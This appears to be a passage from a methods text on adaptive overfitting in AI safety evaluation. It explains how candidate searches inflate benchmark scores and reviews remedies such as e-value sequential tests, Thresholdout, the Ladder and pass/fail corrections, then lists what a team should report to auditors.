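Another weakness of the bar is that a search can lower it by adding mediocre candidates. Each one increases N, which raises K(N) slightly, but it also reduces the standard deviation, which usually matters more. Suppose the team uses such a bar for each checkpoint's lead over the average. After 30 checkpoints whose violation rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the bar is a lead of 4.1 points. The team then adds 30 checkpoints with exactly average scores. K(N) rises from 2.07 to 2.35, but the standard deviation falls to 1.4 points, so the bar drops to 3.3. A checkpoint that failed with a lead of 3.5 points now passes with the same lead.

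Gençay tested this by replaying 12 recorded searches and inserting, after the 30th candidate, 30 near-copies with average scores. The table shows the effect on the bar, measured in annual Sharpe ratio.

| Type of bar | Median change during the flood | Searches in which a later strategy cleared the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.18 | 4 of 12 |
| With a minimum standard deviation, set in advance | −0.05 | 1 of 12 |
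| Never allowed to fall | No fall | 1 of 12 |

A script, not the language models, carried out this attack. Near-copies of earlier candidates made up 69 percent of GPT-4.1's candidates when it could see the plain bar, 65 percent when it could not, and 64 percent with a bar that never fell. The differences are in the direction expected from the theory, but there were only three searches per condition, and the effect almost vanished under other definitions of a near-copy. Gençay also considered replacing N with the number of effectively independent candidates, which was only 6 to 8 per hundred by one measure. That would strengthen the attack, because copies would then lower both parts of the bar.

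### Tests that allow repeated looks

Anytime-valid tests keep their error rate no matter how often the team checks the results. They work like a bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that are fair or unfavorable if the null is true.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that a checkpoint's true violation rate is at least 10 percent. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and tests new prompts one at a time. Each acceptable reply multiplies the stake by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, and each violation halves it. At a true rate of exactly 10 percent, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, so the stake stays the same on average. At a higher rate, it shrinks on average.

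| Prompts tested | Violations so far | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0 | 5.06 |
| 31 | 1 | 2.53 |
| 61 | 1 | 12.8 |
| 70 | 1 | 20.9 |

The team rejects the null hypothesis as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 20 would end with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a game without favorable odds. This is Ville's inequality, and the stake is called an e-value. The team can therefore stop early, continue past the planned end, or check after every prompt. It needs 56 prompts to reject the hypothesis if there are no violations, and each violation adds about 14 more, counting the prompt on which it occurs. For a checkpoint with a true rate of 5 percent, the test takes about 180 prompts on average.

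*Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to research agents that keep inventing trading rules. Each rule receives a share of a fixed budget when the agent registers it, and the shares can never add up to more than one. To be approved, a rule with share π must reach a stake of 1/(0.05π), so 24 rules with equal shares each need 480. Only returns after registration count. An abandoned rule's share doesn't return to the budget, and a modified rule counts as a new rule with its own share. Under these conditions, the chance of ever approving a worthless rule is at most 5 percent, even if the agent uses past results to decide what to register.

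The table shows how often 3,000 simulated research programs approved at least one worthless rule.

| Approval rule | 24 rules fixed in advance | Rules added according to past results |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, repeated as data arrive | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| Stake of 20 for every rule | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| Shared budget | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The figures in the first column are low partly because the simulation charged trading costs, which made most rules worse than the null hypothesis requires. The second column is the more demanding test because its rules had an average return of exactly zero.

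Approval under the shared budget is slow. A rule with a real gain of 14.4 percent a year before costs was approved in 70 percent of simulations, after a median of 2,327 trading days, or about nine years. On real market data, none of the 24 rules came close to approval, and the highest stake was 1.93.

Safety tests can be faster because they aren't limited to one prompt a day. With equal shares for 20 checkpoints, each must reach a stake of 400, which takes 111 prompts without a violation instead of 56. The checkpoints can all answer the same prompts if the team registers the checkpoints first. But if the team builds a checkpoint after seeing results on the first 100 prompts, that checkpoint's bet must start with prompt 101. The method therefore allows repeated looks at incoming data but doesn't solve the problem of reusing a fixed benchmark.

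### The reusable holdout

Teams that must reuse a benchmark can limit how much each answer reveals about it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the team and a locked data set. The team has full access to a second, open set. For each candidate, Thresholdout does the following:

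1. Compute the candidate's error on the open set and on the locked set.
2. Add random noise to a fixed threshold, such as 4 percentage points.
3. If the two errors differ by less than the noisy threshold, return the error on the open set.
4. Otherwise, return the error on the locked set plus random noise, and deduct one from a budget of corrections.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose the selected checkpoint has a violation rate of 3 percent on the open prompts. If its rate on the locked prompts is 5 percent, the team sees only the 3 percent figure and learns that the two rates are close. If the locked rate is 10 percent, the team sees a number near 10 percent, with noise added. The noise keeps the answers from depending much on any single prompt, so the team can't gradually fit its checkpoints to the locked set.

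Dwork and colleagues demonstrated Thresholdout on artificial data in which 10,000 variables had no relation to a random yes-or-no label. Their simulated analyst kept variables whose correlations with the label agreed on the open and locked sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. With 10,000 cases in each set, the classifier scored over 63 percent on the locked set without Thresholdout, although its true accuracy was 50 percent. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was within the 4-point threshold of the true accuracy.

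That threshold is too large for the running example. The highest-scoring of 20 equally good checkpoints has a bias of 3.1 points, so Thresholdout would return the inflated open score about two times in three, if we ignore the noise it adds. With only 300 prompts in each set, the gap between the two scores would often exceed a smaller threshold by chance, and the budget would soon run out.

### The Ladder

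Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, where participants mainly need to know the best score so far. If a new candidate beats the last published score by more than a set step, here 2 percentage points, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. If not, it repeats the last published score.

| Checkpoint | Violations in 300 | Measured rate | Published rate |
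|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 10.3% | 10% |
| 2 | 27 | 9.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 23 | 7.7% | 8% |
| 4 | 19 | 6.3% | 8% |
| 5 | 17 | 5.7% | 6% |

The team never learns that the second checkpoint did slightly better than the first, so it can't build on small differences that are mostly luck. For n items, t candidates and step η, the chance that the published score misses the true error of the best candidate by more than ε + η is at most

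exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4t/η) + 1).

A second version sets the step automatically. It publishes a score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the item-by-item difference between the two candidates. If two checkpoints disagree on 14 of 300 prompts, the new one needs at least four fewer violations for its score to be published. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition through this version, the top ten hardly changed. It also kept the bias small under the majority-vote attack.

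The published score can still be too good, since a checkpoint can beat the previous best by the required step through luck. The protection also weakens if each member of the team has a separate Ladder on the same prompts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard (2015)* gives a bound in which the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### What the guarantees cost

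The table applies the published formulas to 20 candidates. It shows how many items each method needs to guarantee errors of at most 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence.

| Method | Items needed |
|---|---|
| One set, with all candidates fixed in advance | 1,340 |
| A separate new set for every candidate | 27,000 |
| The Ladder, for the best score only | 240,000 |
| Thresholdout, with a budget of one correction | 4.5 million |

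With 300 prompts, the Ladder's formula guarantees only that the published rate is within about 46 percentage points of the true one, and Thresholdout's formula guarantees nothing. The formulas come from worst-case proofs, which must hold even against a deliberate attack, and Dwork and colleagues didn't intend their constants for direct use. Both methods may reduce overfitting in sets much smaller than the formulas require, but a team couldn't prove that they had.

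Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that such bounds often do worse than splitting the data into fresh parts. Their own method, Guess and Check, takes an estimate and a margin of error from any algorithm and checks them on locked data. Failed checks make later guarantees harder to obtain. In their experiments, the method beat the simple methods on datasets of about 2,000 items or more, but most safety teams have fewer.

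Reporting only a pass or fail reveals the least about the test set. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, studied this for medical software, where test sets are small. In one simulation, a developer tested 50 modifications of a model on the same 100 cases, and every modification made the model worse. Testing each at the 10 percent level still led to at least one approval in 75 percent of runs.

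A correction is possible because each test returns only pass or fail, which limits the number of possible histories. Before its tenth test, a team has received nine answers, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible histories, each leading to one next checkpoint. Over all ten tests there are 1,023 possible checkpoints, and dividing the 5 percent error rate among them keeps the correction valid for any adaptive strategy. The next table shows how much stricter this makes the test for whether a checkpoint's true rate is below 10 percent, using 300 reused prompts.

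| Pass-or-fail tests planned | Most violations allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 20 | 6 |

Ten tests are feasible if the checkpoints are good, but twenty are difficult. Feng and colleagues reduced this difficulty by moving the unused error allowance to later tests after each approval and by accounting for the similarity between models. With 800 cases and 15 tests, an average of two useful modifications gained approval under the simple correction, compared with 5.5 under their best method.

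For a team with a few hundred spare prompts, the simplest plan is still to set them aside and use them once, to test the checkpoint it intends to deploy. If the team expects to need several tests, it can fix the number in advance and report only whether each checkpoint passed or failed.

### What the team should report

An outsider needs enough detail to judge how much the search could have raised the score by chance and whether the check was independent of the search. The next table shows how the team could report these details for its checkpoint.

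| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Size and type of search | 20 checkpoints and 3 reruns; later checkpoints built after seeing earlier scores |
| Selection rule | Lowest violation rate among checkpoints that answer at least 95% of harmless requests |
| Score that won | 9 violations in 300 prompts, 3.0% |
| Data used for the check | 300 prompts from the same collection, set aside before the search and used once |
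| Result of the check | 18 violations, 6.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 8.7% |
| Difficulty of the new prompts | Average rate of all 20 checkpoints: 5.1% on the old prompts, 5.3% on the new |
| Test and sensitivity | One-sided two-sample test, chosen in advance, p = 0.038; 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 7.1% |
| Other tests | Every other test the team ran, whatever the result |
| Judge | Version, and its agreement with human labels on a sample of replies |

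If several prompts share a template, the report should also give the number of templates, and the intervals should account for it. The score matrix should accompany the report so that outsiders can recalculate BBC-CV, PBO and the Reality Check. The matrix can contain item numbers instead of the harmful prompts.

The outsider also has to know that the team fixed the prompts, the selection rule and the test before it saw the results. At registration, Benhamou and colleagues record each trading rule's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. The team could publish a fingerprint of its locked prompts and analysis plan before the search and show the files to an auditor afterwards. A dated copy held by someone outside the team is stronger evidence than one in the team's records.

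Gençay published complete records of the searches, so a program can recompute every decision to accept a strategy or stop. Recomputing these decisions confirms that the search followed its stated rules, but not that the records include every search the team ran. An auditor should therefore also compare the number of reported candidates with independent records, such as the computing bills or the judge's usage log.
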